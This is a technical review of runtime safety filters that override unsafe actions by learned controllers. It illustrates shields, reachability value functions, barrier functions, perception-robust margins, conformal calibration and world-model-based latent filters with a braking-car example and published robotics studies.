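# Runtime safety filters for image-based control and open-ended agents

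## What a safety filter needs before it can override an action

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would lead to failure. The controller may be a neural network, a planning program or a person. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters, for example, carry a system of this kind that takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Machine learning has made filters more attractive because a learned controller can do very well on average and still do something disastrous in a situation nobody tried. A filter lets engineers use such a controller without first understanding how it works.

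A classical safety filter needs three things: a short list of numbers that describes the current situation, a model of how those numbers change with each action, and a written definition of failure. A robot that sees through a camera comes with none of these, and neither does a language model that sends emails and edits files through software tools. Researchers now try to supply the missing pieces, mostly by learning them from data. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the filter used the original for.

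### One car and its brakes

A car is driving straight at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s². The *state* s is the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state, f(s, a), from the current state and the action a, which is how hard the car brakes or accelerates over the next 0.1 s. The *task policy* is whatever drives the car, and in this example it always proposes holding 20 m/s. The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure, which here are those where the distance is below zero, meaning the car is inside the obstacle.

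Checking the car only against the failure set would not prevent a crash. At 39 m the car has hit nothing, but at this speed it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid crashing. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that violate no constraint now can still lead to a state where catastrophe is unavoidable. The *unsafe set* contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. It is larger than the failure set and much harder to find. *The Safety Filter*, a 2023 review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, gives the example of a drone that has not collided with anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to miss it.

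A robot can easily stay out of the unsafe set by never moving, but then it is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. A useful filter therefore has to find the edge of the unsafe set fairly exactly and leave the task policy alone until the last safe moment, when it hands control to a *fallback policy*, which for the car is full braking.

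### The value function and the switching rule

A *safety value function*, V, gives each state a score that is negative exactly when the state lies in the unsafe set. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The term ℓ(s) measures how far the state currently is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. For the car, it is the distance. The expression V(f(s, a)) is the score of the state that follows if the car takes action a, and the maximum picks the action that leads to the highest score. The outer minimum keeps the lowest value reached, so a crash now still counts even if the car could back away afterwards. V appears on both sides, so one cannot evaluate the formula directly. The usual method starts with V equal to ℓ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, working backwards in time, until the scores stop changing.

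For the car, V can be calculated by hand. While the car moves forward, V is the distance minus the stopping distance, d − v²/10, which is the gap that would remain if it braked fully from now on. At 45 m and 20 m/s, V is 5 m. The Bellman equation gives the same value. If the car brakes for 0.1 s, it covers 1.975 m and slows to 19.5 m/s, from which it needs another 38.025 m to stop, leaving 5 m. If it holds its speed for 0.1 s, the distance falls to 43 m and it still needs 40 m to stop, leaving 3 m. Braking is therefore the better action, and the equation takes the smaller of its value, 5 m, and the present distance, 45 m.

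The switching rule that Hsu and colleagues give runs the proposed action if V is at least zero in the state it leads to. Otherwise it runs the fallback action, the one with the highest V afterwards. For the car, with a check every 0.1 s:

| Distance now | Distance if the car holds its speed | V in that next state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 43 m | 3 | accept |
| 43 m | 41 m | 1 | accept |
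| 41 m | 39 m | −1 | refuse and brake |

The car brakes at 41 m and stops with a metre to spare.

Testing the next state matters because a rule that tests only the present state can brake too late. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a more compact version that switches according to the sign of V in the present state. Taken literally, that version lets the car continue at 41 m, where V is still 1, and starts braking at 39 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. Switching as soon as V drops below 2 would fix this, because that margin equals the amount V falls in one step at constant speed.

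A check that looks one step ahead protects the car forever because every action it accepts leads to a state from which the fallback still works, and the same is then true at the next check. Hsu and colleagues prove this for filters in general, and point out that a filter can go without ever using its fallback as long as the fallback remains available. The argument doesn't depend on the task, so an engineer can build the filter without knowing what the task policy is for, and train the task policy without considering safety.

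The argument depends on where the car starts (no filter helps at 39 m) and on the dynamics being right. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so at 45 m it can no longer stop in time. A filter that still assumes 5 m/s² would wait until 41 m as before, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. The standard remedy is to add a disturbance d to the dynamics and plan for the worst one, so that the last term of the equation becomes the maximum over a of the minimum over d of V(f(s, a, d)). If d covers every braking strength between 4 and 5 m/s², the filter is safe in the wet but brakes about 10 m earlier than necessary in the dry.

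Another assumption is that the filter can act in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists practical requirements for safe switching, including fresh state estimates and enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. For the car, a distance reading that is 0.1 s old is wrong by 2 m, and the filter had a margin of only 1 m. According to the survey, the filter also needs rules for when to give control back. Without them, a task policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary causes what Hsu and colleagues describe as control chatter, in which the filter repeatedly switches on and off and the machine moves jerkily.

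### Four families of filter

Shields are a family of safety filters from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "in the next step". They turn the rule into an automaton, a finite diagram of states and permitted moves, and combine it with a coarse finite model of the environment. This produces a game between the agent and its environment, which they solve to find every state from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that stay among those states. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Inflow can reach 2 litres a second, outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep any new setting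 for three seconds. The game has 602 states, and solving it produces a limit that was not written into the rule. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six more.

When a shield can't guarantee safety absolutely, it can use a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that accept an action if the chance of failure over a set number of steps would stay within a limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues point out that repeated actions can still push the total risk over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps and an action carries a 10% risk each time. The shield can accept the action at every step, because safe behaviour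 afterwards would always keep the risk within the limit. But an agent that takes it four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works with continuous quantities such as position and speed and solves the Bellman equation more or less directly. In continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of all possible states. The method treats safety as a pursuit game in which the controller steers away from the failure set while a worst-case disturbance (wind, a worn motor, another driver) pushes the system toward it. Rufus Isaacs developed this approach at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The solution gives the whole unsafe set and the best fallback action at every grid point. A filter built on it interferes as little as any filter can, up to numerical error. Because that error matters near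 the boundary of the unsafe set, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) recommends treating a thin band around the boundary as uncertain when the solver runs at reduced precision.

A filter that uses a control barrier function makes smoother corrections but gives up the exact unsafe set. The barrier function h depends on the state and is zero or more on some set of safe states. The filter lets h fall no faster than α(h), which shrinks to zero as h does, so the car may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly. At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. With h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = h, a car at 20 m/s has to begin slowing at 60 m. One that first appears at 45 m has to brake at 3.75 m/s² immediately, whereas the switching rule would have let it continue and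 then braked hard. Finding a valid h is difficult. Distance alone does not work, because at any given instant the brakes change the speed and not the distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a geometric constraint may not guarantee that any available action will prevent a later violation.

At every check, model-predictive shielding simulates one step of the task policy followed by a complete backup plan. It accepts the step if the simulated path avoids failure and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. It computes no value function and, despite its name, needs neither an automaton nor a discrete model. From 43 m, the car would drive to 41 m, brake, and stop in time, so the filter accepts the step. From 41 m, the simulated car crashes, so the filter refuses the step and runs the backup plan it verified one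 check earlier. This matches the value function's answer here only because full braking is the best possible fallback. With a gentler backup that brakes at 4 m/s², the filter would have refused at the outset. Kim and colleagues attribute this caution to the filter's structure, which tests whether the backup would work after one step of the task policy and ignores whether that policy was about to steer round the obstacle. A variant named gatekeeper mitigates the problem by trying longer stretches of the task policy before switching to the backup.

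### Why these methods stop at small systems

A grid with 100 points along each state variable has 10⁶ cells for three variables and 10¹² for six. Storing one number per cell for six variables takes several terabytes, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). A robot arm usually has at least two variables per joint, position and speed, so a seven-joint arm would need at least 10²⁸ cells. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of Hamilton–Jacobi methods at six continuous variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still puts it at roughly five or six.

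Below that limit, faster hardware now makes it possible to recompute the unsafe set while the robot moves, where earlier work precomputed it over minutes or hours. Weekly and Bayen solve a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 ms on a single workstation graphics card, using 31 grid points per variable. With 51 grid points per variable, the same problem takes 0.22 s. They write that they "only move the constants" and that the exponential growth is unchanged.

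A coarser grid reduces the computation, but it can also remove the guarantee that justified the method. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports an attempt to compute the value function for a vehicle with six state variables. Even with a coarser grid, the computation took more than 115 hours. The controller then crashed the simulated vehicle before it finished three laps, because interpolating between such widely spaced grid points was too imprecise.

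Shields can handle more states. Könighofer and colleagues report models with billions of states, partly because a shield can ignore anything irrelevant to safety, such as where a delivery drone is heading. But nine variables with ten values each are enough to produce a billion states. Barrier functions and model-predictive shielding don't use a grid and can handle larger systems, provided that someone has written down the dynamics. Barrier functions also need a valid h, and model-predictive shielding needs a dependable backup plan.

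If the car's two numbers are replaced with a colour camera image of 128 by 128 pixels, the filter has to handle 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, the number of possible images would have 14,797 digits. Pixels are also not a state in the required sense, because a single frame may show where the obstacle is but cannot show how fast the car is going. There is also no formula for how pixels change when the car brakes. Könighofer and colleagues warn that when a classical filter relies on a vision system, the shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system classified the object correctly.

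The definition of failure is also missing. For a collision, one can write ℓ as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues use a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, where failure means a spill. A spill is easy to see in a photograph, but it is hard to say what distance to measure, and there is no convenient equation for how loose sweets move in a soft bag. Toppling a crowded shelf presents much the same problem. These failures also have unsafe sets. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though none has left the bag yet.

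### World models

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings of a robot's observations and actions to predict what will happen next. Its two main parts are an encoder and a transition model. The *encoder* turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a *latent state*, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the current situation. The *transition model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In the car example, the latent state replaces distance and speed, and the transition model replaces f.

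Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers in a latent state mean. Some world models learn by reconstructing the image from the latent state, so the latent state must contain whatever the reconstruction needs. Others learn by comparing each predicted latent state with the encoding of the image that actually followed. In the general form that Nakamura and colleagues describe, the encoder receives the model's latest prediction along with the new image, so it can retain information that a single frame does not show, such as speed.

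Once trained, the model can take a latent state and a series of candidate actions and predict the latent states that follow, without new camera images. A filter can check those predictions for failures before the robot moves. In a simulated driving test by Nakamura and colleagues, the latent state has 544 numbers, about a ninetieth as many as the image. That is still too many to compute the value function on a grid, so they approximate it with a second neural network. The resulting filter has the same structure as the one for the braking car, but with learned components in place of exact ones.

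Hsu and colleagues observe that filters that use learned value functions have been useful in practice but provide no guarantees by themselves. A score of +1 from a formula means there is a metre to spare, but a neural network may give the same score only because its training data included no bag like this one.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* is one way to recover part of what was lost without changing the network. It sets the threshold using examples held out from training, to bound the *miss rate*, the share of hazardous actions that the filter accepts.

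Suppose a model gives each proposed action a danger score, with higher scores for more dangerous actions, and engineers want to miss at most 5% of hazards. (A safety value function gives dangerous actions low values, so they would flip its sign first.) They score 99 held-out actions known to be hazardous and set the threshold at the fifth-smallest score, say 0.31. The filter then refuses any action that scores 0.31 or more.

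The filter misses a new hazard only if the hazard scores below 0.31, which would place it among the lowest five of the hundred hazards, counting the new one. If the new hazard is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the hundred ranks, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 100. With n held-out hazards and a target miss rate r, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is r(n + 1) rounded down. With fewer than 19 held-out hazards and a 5% target, k is zero, and only a filter that refuses every action meets the target.

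The 5% miss rate doesn't depend on the model being accurate, which is both the method's appeal and its weakness. If the danger scores were pure noise, the calculation would still achieve 5%, but by setting the threshold so low that the filter also refused about 95% of safe actions. The method puts no bound on the share of safe actions refused, the *false refusal rate*, so this has to be measured separately. The 5% is also an average over random draws of the 99 hazards, and with one particular set the true miss rate can easily be two percentage points higher or lower.

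The whole argument depends on the condition "of the same kind". Formally, the hundred scores, old and new together, must be *exchangeable*, meaning that they would have been just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. It fails if the ninety-nine old scores come from video frames of a single near-crash and the next hazard comes from a different road, or if the old hazards were recorded in dry weather and the car now drives in rain. The filter itself can also break the condition, because its overrides can lead the robot into situations it seldom reached when the calibration data were collected without the filter.

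## Shielding agents that see images through a small hand-built model

A filter can use different input from the agent it checks. A driving agent can use all 49,152 numbers in a camera image while its filter uses only the distance to the obstacle and the speed of the car. The filter then stays as small as the one for the braking car, but its safety depends on where those two numbers come from. Researchers tried most of the possible sources between 2020 and 2022. Much of the work since 2025 deals with what to do when the numbers are wrong.

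### An object detector and a proved rule

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) put an object detector between the camera image and the filter. The detector is a small neural network that returns the positions of the objects that matter for safety. The agent still learns from the whole image by trial and error. In one of their games, the agent must collect X's and avoid O's. The detector reports only the positions of the O's and the agent, so the agent has to learn about the X's from the pixels.

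The positions go into a rule that KeYmaera X, a computer program for proving theorems, has shown to keep the system safe. For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the rule permits an acceleration a if

d − ε > [v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)] / 2B

Here d is the detected distance, v the speed, B the strongest braking, T the time between checks, and ε an allowance for errors in the detected positions. The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers before the next check plus the distance it then needs to stop. If the car in the braking example holds 20 m/s, this total is 2 + 40 = 42 m. With ε at zero, the rule allows that speed at 43 m and rejects it at 41 m, as the value function did.

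When an action breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with one chosen at random from the permitted actions. Hunt and colleagues prefer this to a fixed fallback because the agent probably learns to avoid unsafe actions if their results are unpredictable. If the filter always swapped an unsafe action for the same safe one, the agent could not tell the two apart.

The detector learned from images that a program made by pasting one picture of each object at random places on a single background. In four simple simulations, an unfiltered agent took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while the filtered agent took none. The filter barely reduced the reward, and in a task where one car follows another, the reward rose from 529 to 967. In one simulation, an agent could gain from hitting an obstacle, because the collision scattered new messes that it earned points for cleaning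 up.

The proof of safety depends on four assumptions. The first is that every detected position is within ε of the true one. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". That is fair for simulations in which every object always has the same size and appearance, but much less fair for a real street.

### Widening the margin by the perception error

Suppose the car's distance estimate can be up to 3 m wrong. When the estimate is 43 m, the true distance may be only 40 m, which is exactly what the car needs to stop, so it must brake by then. A filter that ignored the error would brake at an estimated 41 m, as before. The obstacle might then be only 38 m away, and the car would hit it at about 4.5 m/s. The wider margin prevents this, but it makes a car with an accurate estimate stop 3 m earlier than necessary.

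Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked this out for barrier functions in general. An ordinary barrier filter lets h fall no faster than α(h). A *measurement-robust control barrier function* has to satisfy a stricter condition at the estimated state x̂:

ḣ(x̂, u) + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

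The first term, ḣ, is the rate at which h changes under the control input u, and ε is now the largest possible error in the estimate. The constants L₁ and L₂ measure how much the left-hand side can change when the state changes slightly. With h = d − v²/10, α(h) = h and an error only in the distance, L₁ is 1 and L₂ is 0. A car at 20 m/s must then begin slowing at an estimated 63 m, compared with 60 m under the ordinary barrier filter.

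If the speed could also be wrong, L₂ would no longer be zero, and braking harder would require a larger margin. With a large enough error, no action satisfies the condition. Engineers often let the controller violate the condition with a heavy penalty, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed version does not necessarily keep the system safe.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate its position and tilt. They set the error bound ε to 0.2. With an ordinary barrier filter, the Segway left its safe range of tilt. With the robust filter it stayed inside, even though the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the bound on which the guarantee depends.

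The guarantee requires an error bound that holds for every image, whereas machine learning research usually studies average error. Dean and colleagues leave finding such a bound to future work and instead assume a formula in which the error shrinks as the number of training examples near the current state grows. An engineer would therefore need training images from every part of the safe set.

The error bound is still the difficult part. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known bound. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that earlier methods assume a fixed bound, and develops an adaptive version for out-of-distribution measurements.

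*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sets its margin by conformal calibration. It uses held-out examples to estimate how large the perception errors usually are, and the filter subtracts a corresponding amount from h. Each of several risk levels has its own margin. If 95% of the car's distance errors were below 3 m, the margin would again be 3 m, but about one error in twenty would exceed it.

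### Looking ahead in a simulator

A filter for a video game can avoid inferring the game's state from images, because the program that runs the game already holds the true state. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used this in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* to shield agents that play Atari games using screen images. The console has only 128 bytes of memory. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, can run the game forward from any point to show what an action would lead to.

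They wrote 43 safety properties for about thirty games, such as not losing a life or not overheating the gun in *Assault*. They detected violations from the life counter, the score and the colours of particular pixels. Without a shield, the best agents then available all violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

Before each move, the shield simulates the next few steps and blocks any action that leaves no safe way to continue within those steps. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18⁵ (about 1.9 million) five-step sequences to check. To save time, the shield first simulates what the agent would do by default and explores alternatives only if that proves unsafe.

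A five-step shield prevented violations of the properties that Giacobbe and colleagues call shallow, where the mistake happens at most ten frames before the violation, but it did little for the rest. One of the two agents they shielded violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield. In *Bowling*, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw, and a shield that looked that far ahead would be much too slow.

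The braking car would have the same problem. It travels about 10 m in five steps of 0.1 s, so a five-step shield would accept every action until the obstacle was about 10 m away, some 30 m too late. Model-predictive shielding avoids this because its simulated path has to end somewhere safe. The Atari shield has no such requirement, and when it finds no safe path, it allows the agent's original action.

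A robot driving on a street has no emulator of it, but *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaced the Atari emulator with a learned world model.

### Learning an automaton from experience

Without a simulator, the filter can try to build its discrete model while the agent trains. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) records every sequence of actions and results in a tree. An algorithm then merges points in the tree from which the same actions have led to the same results. The merged tree is an automaton, on which the shield solves a safety game like the one for the water tank. Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried in a given situation if that action ended badly in a similar one.

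Early in training, two situations can look alike just because there is little data on either, so the algorithm merges them only when they share a long enough sequence of results. The shield also treats untried actions as safe, since otherwise the agent could never explore.

In a car-racing game, the agent receives a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels. The shield receives only the car's position (on the road, on the grass or against the wall) and the direction of the road ahead (left, right or straight). A short program reads both from the colours of chosen pixels. The shield reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun out of control from roughly 180 to 40, a drop of about 77%.

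The shield could not prevent every failure, because it starts without a model and has to learn from some failures. Waga and colleagues prove safety only once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Merging can also go too far. In a task where a robot follows a pavement, the average reward fell from 0.93 to 0.67, probably because the shield blocked useful as well as dangerous exploration.

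### Tracking every state the agent might be in

Sometimes an observation fits several states that call for different responses. A single camera frame might show that an obstacle is 35 m away but not whether the car is moving at 15 m/s or 20 m/s. The car needs 22.5 m to stop at the lower speed and 40 m at the higher, so a cautious filter has to assume 20 m/s. One step later, the distance will have fallen by 1.5 m or 2 m, so the filter can rule out one of the speeds.

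Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields that do this systematically. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in. After each action, it computes which states the agent could have reached from these and removes those that do not fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe whichever of the remaining states is the true one. The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

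In one test by Carr and colleagues, an agent tries to reach a door without meeting a faster robot that it often cannot see. When the robot could be in so many places that the shield forbids most moves, the agent can scan the whole grid to find it. Over 5,000 training episodes, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average across six such tasks, while a shielded agent never did. When the researchers gradually switched the shield off during training, the agent broke the rule only 27 times, so it had learned much of the safe behaviour.

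These were grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, and none of the agents saw images. The computation the method requires also grows quickly. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of observations that fit more than one state, and builds the shield from smaller ones to keep the computation manageable.

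More recent shields of this kind account for perception errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception model outputs a set of possible states, and conformal calibration makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then picks actions that suit every state in the set.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also uses the history of observations. In one of its tests, an aircraft must stay on the runway while taxiing, guided by a learned model that reports one of 16 positions and often confuses them. A shield that used just the latest report could reduce failures only by blocking almost every action.

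Shields that used the history did better, but the results are still poor. In one comparison, the best shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5%. A simpler version, which kept a single probability estimate for each state, failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. When a task has 50 states but only three different observations, calculation cannot recover information that the sensor did not measure.

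### A language model behind a four-number filter

The controller can be arbitrarily complex if the filter has a small, reliable state. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to drive a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The model received a text prompt with the robot's position, its distance to the goal and laser scanner readings, and output speeds and turning rates for the next three steps.

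The filter represents the robot by four numbers, two for its position and two for the sine and cosine of its heading. It uses 600 steps of recorded driving in an empty space instead of a written model of the dynamics. It calculates from these steps a region that contains everywhere the robot could end up under the proposed plan. If the region overlaps an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan. If that fails, it falls back on the last plan it found safe, which ends with the robot at a standstill.

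The robot never hit anything in these tests. Checking a plan took between 0.04 and 0.22 s, depending on its length and the number of obstacles, while GPT-4o could produce at most about 1.5 plans a second. Hafez and colleagues found that the prompt's wording affected how well the model planned, and that some wordings made it fail altogether. The safety proof does not depend on how the model chooses its plans, so it holds whatever the wording, and a newer model could replace GPT-4o without any change to the filter.

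The proof assumes that the robot senses every obstacle instantly and that no obstacle moves. In another test, with a real vehicle, ten motion-capture cameras around the laboratory tracked the vehicle's position. The study is therefore good evidence that a small filter can control a very complex agent, but it provides little evidence about filters that must rely on an ordinary camera.

By 2026, researchers were attaching similar filters to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two earlier filters, one that prevents collisions and one that enforces semantic rules, that work without changing the underlying model. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), the barrier function is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle minus a safety threshold. With this filter, a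 real robot arm went around a fragile bottle and finished its task.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that if an obstacle blocks the way, the safe action closest to the proposed one may keep the robot waiting at the obstacle's edge indefinitely. The paper's method keeps the safety condition strict and adds a preference for actions that lead around the obstacle.

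### Missed objects and missing variables

A margin protects against small errors in an obstacle's estimated position, but not against an obstacle that the detector misses. The detector that Hunt and colleagues used reports an object only if its score is at least 0.5. If an obstacle scores 0.49, the filter receives no position for ε to correct. Nobody knows how to bound such errors for scenes unlike the training data. Conformal calibration can estimate how often they occur on a familiar road in daylight, but the estimate may not hold at night.

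*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reviews other ways to recover the shapes, positions and speeds of obstacles, all of which have gaps. Methods that build a three-dimensional model of the scene assume that nothing moves, because they cannot update the model fast enough. One depth-based method keeps no history, so it cannot estimate how fast an obstacle is approaching. The paper instead trains a network to imitate a filter that has access to the true positions. The network's only input is colour images, so the robot needs no hand-built description while it is running, but someone still has to supply one for training.

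Even a perfect detector reports only the quantities its designer chose. For a car, position and speed are obvious choices. For the robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, an engineer might choose the positions of the gripper and the bag. But those positions can be the same whether the sweets are at the bottom of the bag or piled up at the opening. The filter could not distinguish the two cases, so it would either block a safe lift or allow one that spills the sweets.

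## Computing a filter inside a learned world model

The filters in the previous section depend on hand-chosen variables, and nobody knows which variables to choose for an open bag of sweets. A world model removes the need to choose them and supplies the dynamics, but not an unsafe set. A filter can work without an unsafe set by running the world model forward many times before each action and counting the failures. The alternative is to solve the safety Bellman equation inside the world model, which takes more work beforehand but yields a value function.

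### Counting failures in simulated futures

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a filter that counts failures for agents playing Atari games from screen images. It uses DreamerV3, a general-purpose world model that trains alongside the agent, with an added output that predicts a cost for each latent state. The cost is zero if the state obeys the game's safety rule and a fixed positive number otherwise. This requires labels for which states break the rule, but no hand-written description of how the game works.

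When the task policy proposes an action, the filter simulates 512 futures. Each begins with the proposed action and then follows the task policy, for 15 steps in all. The futures differ because the world model and the policy both involve chance. The filter accepts the action if at least 99% of the futures contain no violation, so it refuses if six or more contain one. The target is a 90% chance of staying safe, and the other nine percentage points allow for errors in the estimate. After a refusal, control passes to a fallback policy, a second network trained inside the same world model to minimise the predicted cost and ignore the game's score.

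Prediction errors accumulate over a simulation because each prediction builds on the last. Instead of simulating more than 15 steps, Goodall and Belardinelli trained another network, a *safety critic*, to estimate the cost that would follow the last simulated step if the task policy continued to act. With this estimate, the filter looks 30 steps ahead, compared with five for the Atari shield that used a real emulator.

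With an exact world model, 512 samples would put the estimated chance of a violation within nine percentage points of the true chance about 1,999 times in 2,000. The corresponding result for a learned model requires the model's next-state probabilities to be almost exactly right in every state, with a total error of at most 0.003 for a 30-step horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that this assumption is "quite strong".

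The tests covered five games, with ten million interactions in each. Violations during training fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in *KungFuMaster*, from 877,499 to 66,248 in *DoubleDunk*, and by between 21% and 45% in the other three games. In *Seaquest* the best score also rose, from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because an agent that avoids being hit or running out of oxygen survives longer and scores more points. In *Enduro*, a driving game, two older agents with no filter crashed less often than the filtered one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Thousands of violations remained in every game, partly because the filter learns from scratch and gives little protection early on.

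The method also has a problem that better training would not fix. It estimates whether the *task policy* would fail, whereas a safety value function shows whether failure is still avoidable. No fixed horizon suits every speed. At 20 m/s, the braking car would brake too late with a horizon of 15 steps, just as it did with the Atari shield's five, and with 30 steps it would brake at 60 m, 20 m too early. About 20 steps would be right at that speed, but at 10 m/s ten would be enough.

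### Training the latent safety filter

Nakamura and colleagues' *latent safety filter* computes an unsafe set that depends on neither a horizon nor the task policy. Training starts with recordings, some of which must show failures, because a world model cannot predict a spill if its data contain nothing like one. For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories on a real robot arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of these, a person used it to lift the bag without spilling in 150, and the person spilled sweets on the table in the other 150. Nobody had to demonstrate how to rescue a lift that was going wrong.

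The next component is a *failure classifier*, a small network that replaces the written definition of failure. A person looks through each recording and marks the first frame in which sweets have spilled. Every frame from then on counts as a failure and every earlier frame as safe. Labelling all 1,300 recordings took one of the researchers about two and a half hours. The network ℓ then learns to score latent states by minimising

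average over safe frames of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failed frames of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

Here z is the latent state of a frame and δ is a positive constant. The first average reaches zero when every safe frame scores at least δ, and the second when every failed frame scores −δ or less. Without δ, the network could bring both averages to zero by scoring every frame zero.

The classifier takes the place of the distance in the braking example, and the safety Bellman equation can use it in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues solve a slightly altered version:

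V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

The next latent state, z′, is the world model's prediction for action a, and E averages over z′ if the prediction is random. The discount γ is just below 1, and setting it to 1 would give back the original equation.

### Why the equation needs a discount

The original equation can have more than one solution. If a car is parked 10 m from an obstacle with its engine off, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{10, V}, which is true for every V up to 10. One solution is V = −5, which would put the parked car in the unsafe set. The grid method avoids this by starting from V = ℓ and working backwards, but a neural network starts from random values and could settle on a wrong solution. With the discount, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) × 10 + γ × min{10, V}, and its only solution is V = 10.

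The discount makes the update a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two guesses for V closer together by at least a fixed factor. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this guarantees convergence to a unique value function for temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly adjusts the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. The guarantee is weaker in practice because a neural network can only approximate the update. Fisac and colleagues introduced the discount in 2019, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same reason for it.

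The discount also makes distant failures count for less. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If ℓ is 1 until a spill and −1 afterwards, and a spill is unavoidable but k steps away, the discounted equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, V is already positive seven steps before the spill, so the filter would treat the bag as safe even though the spill is unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.9999, which keeps V negative up to 6,931 steps before the spill, or more than seven minutes at their robot's 15 steps a second.

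### Learning from short imagined rollouts

The latent state has far too many numbers for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues solve the equation by reinforcement learning. They encode a random image from the recordings and let the fallback policy choose actions inside the world model, which produces a sequence of predictions called an imagined rollout. The real robot does nothing during this stage, so it can't spill anything. At each step, training moves V closer to the right-hand side of the equation and moves the fallback policy towards actions with a higher V.

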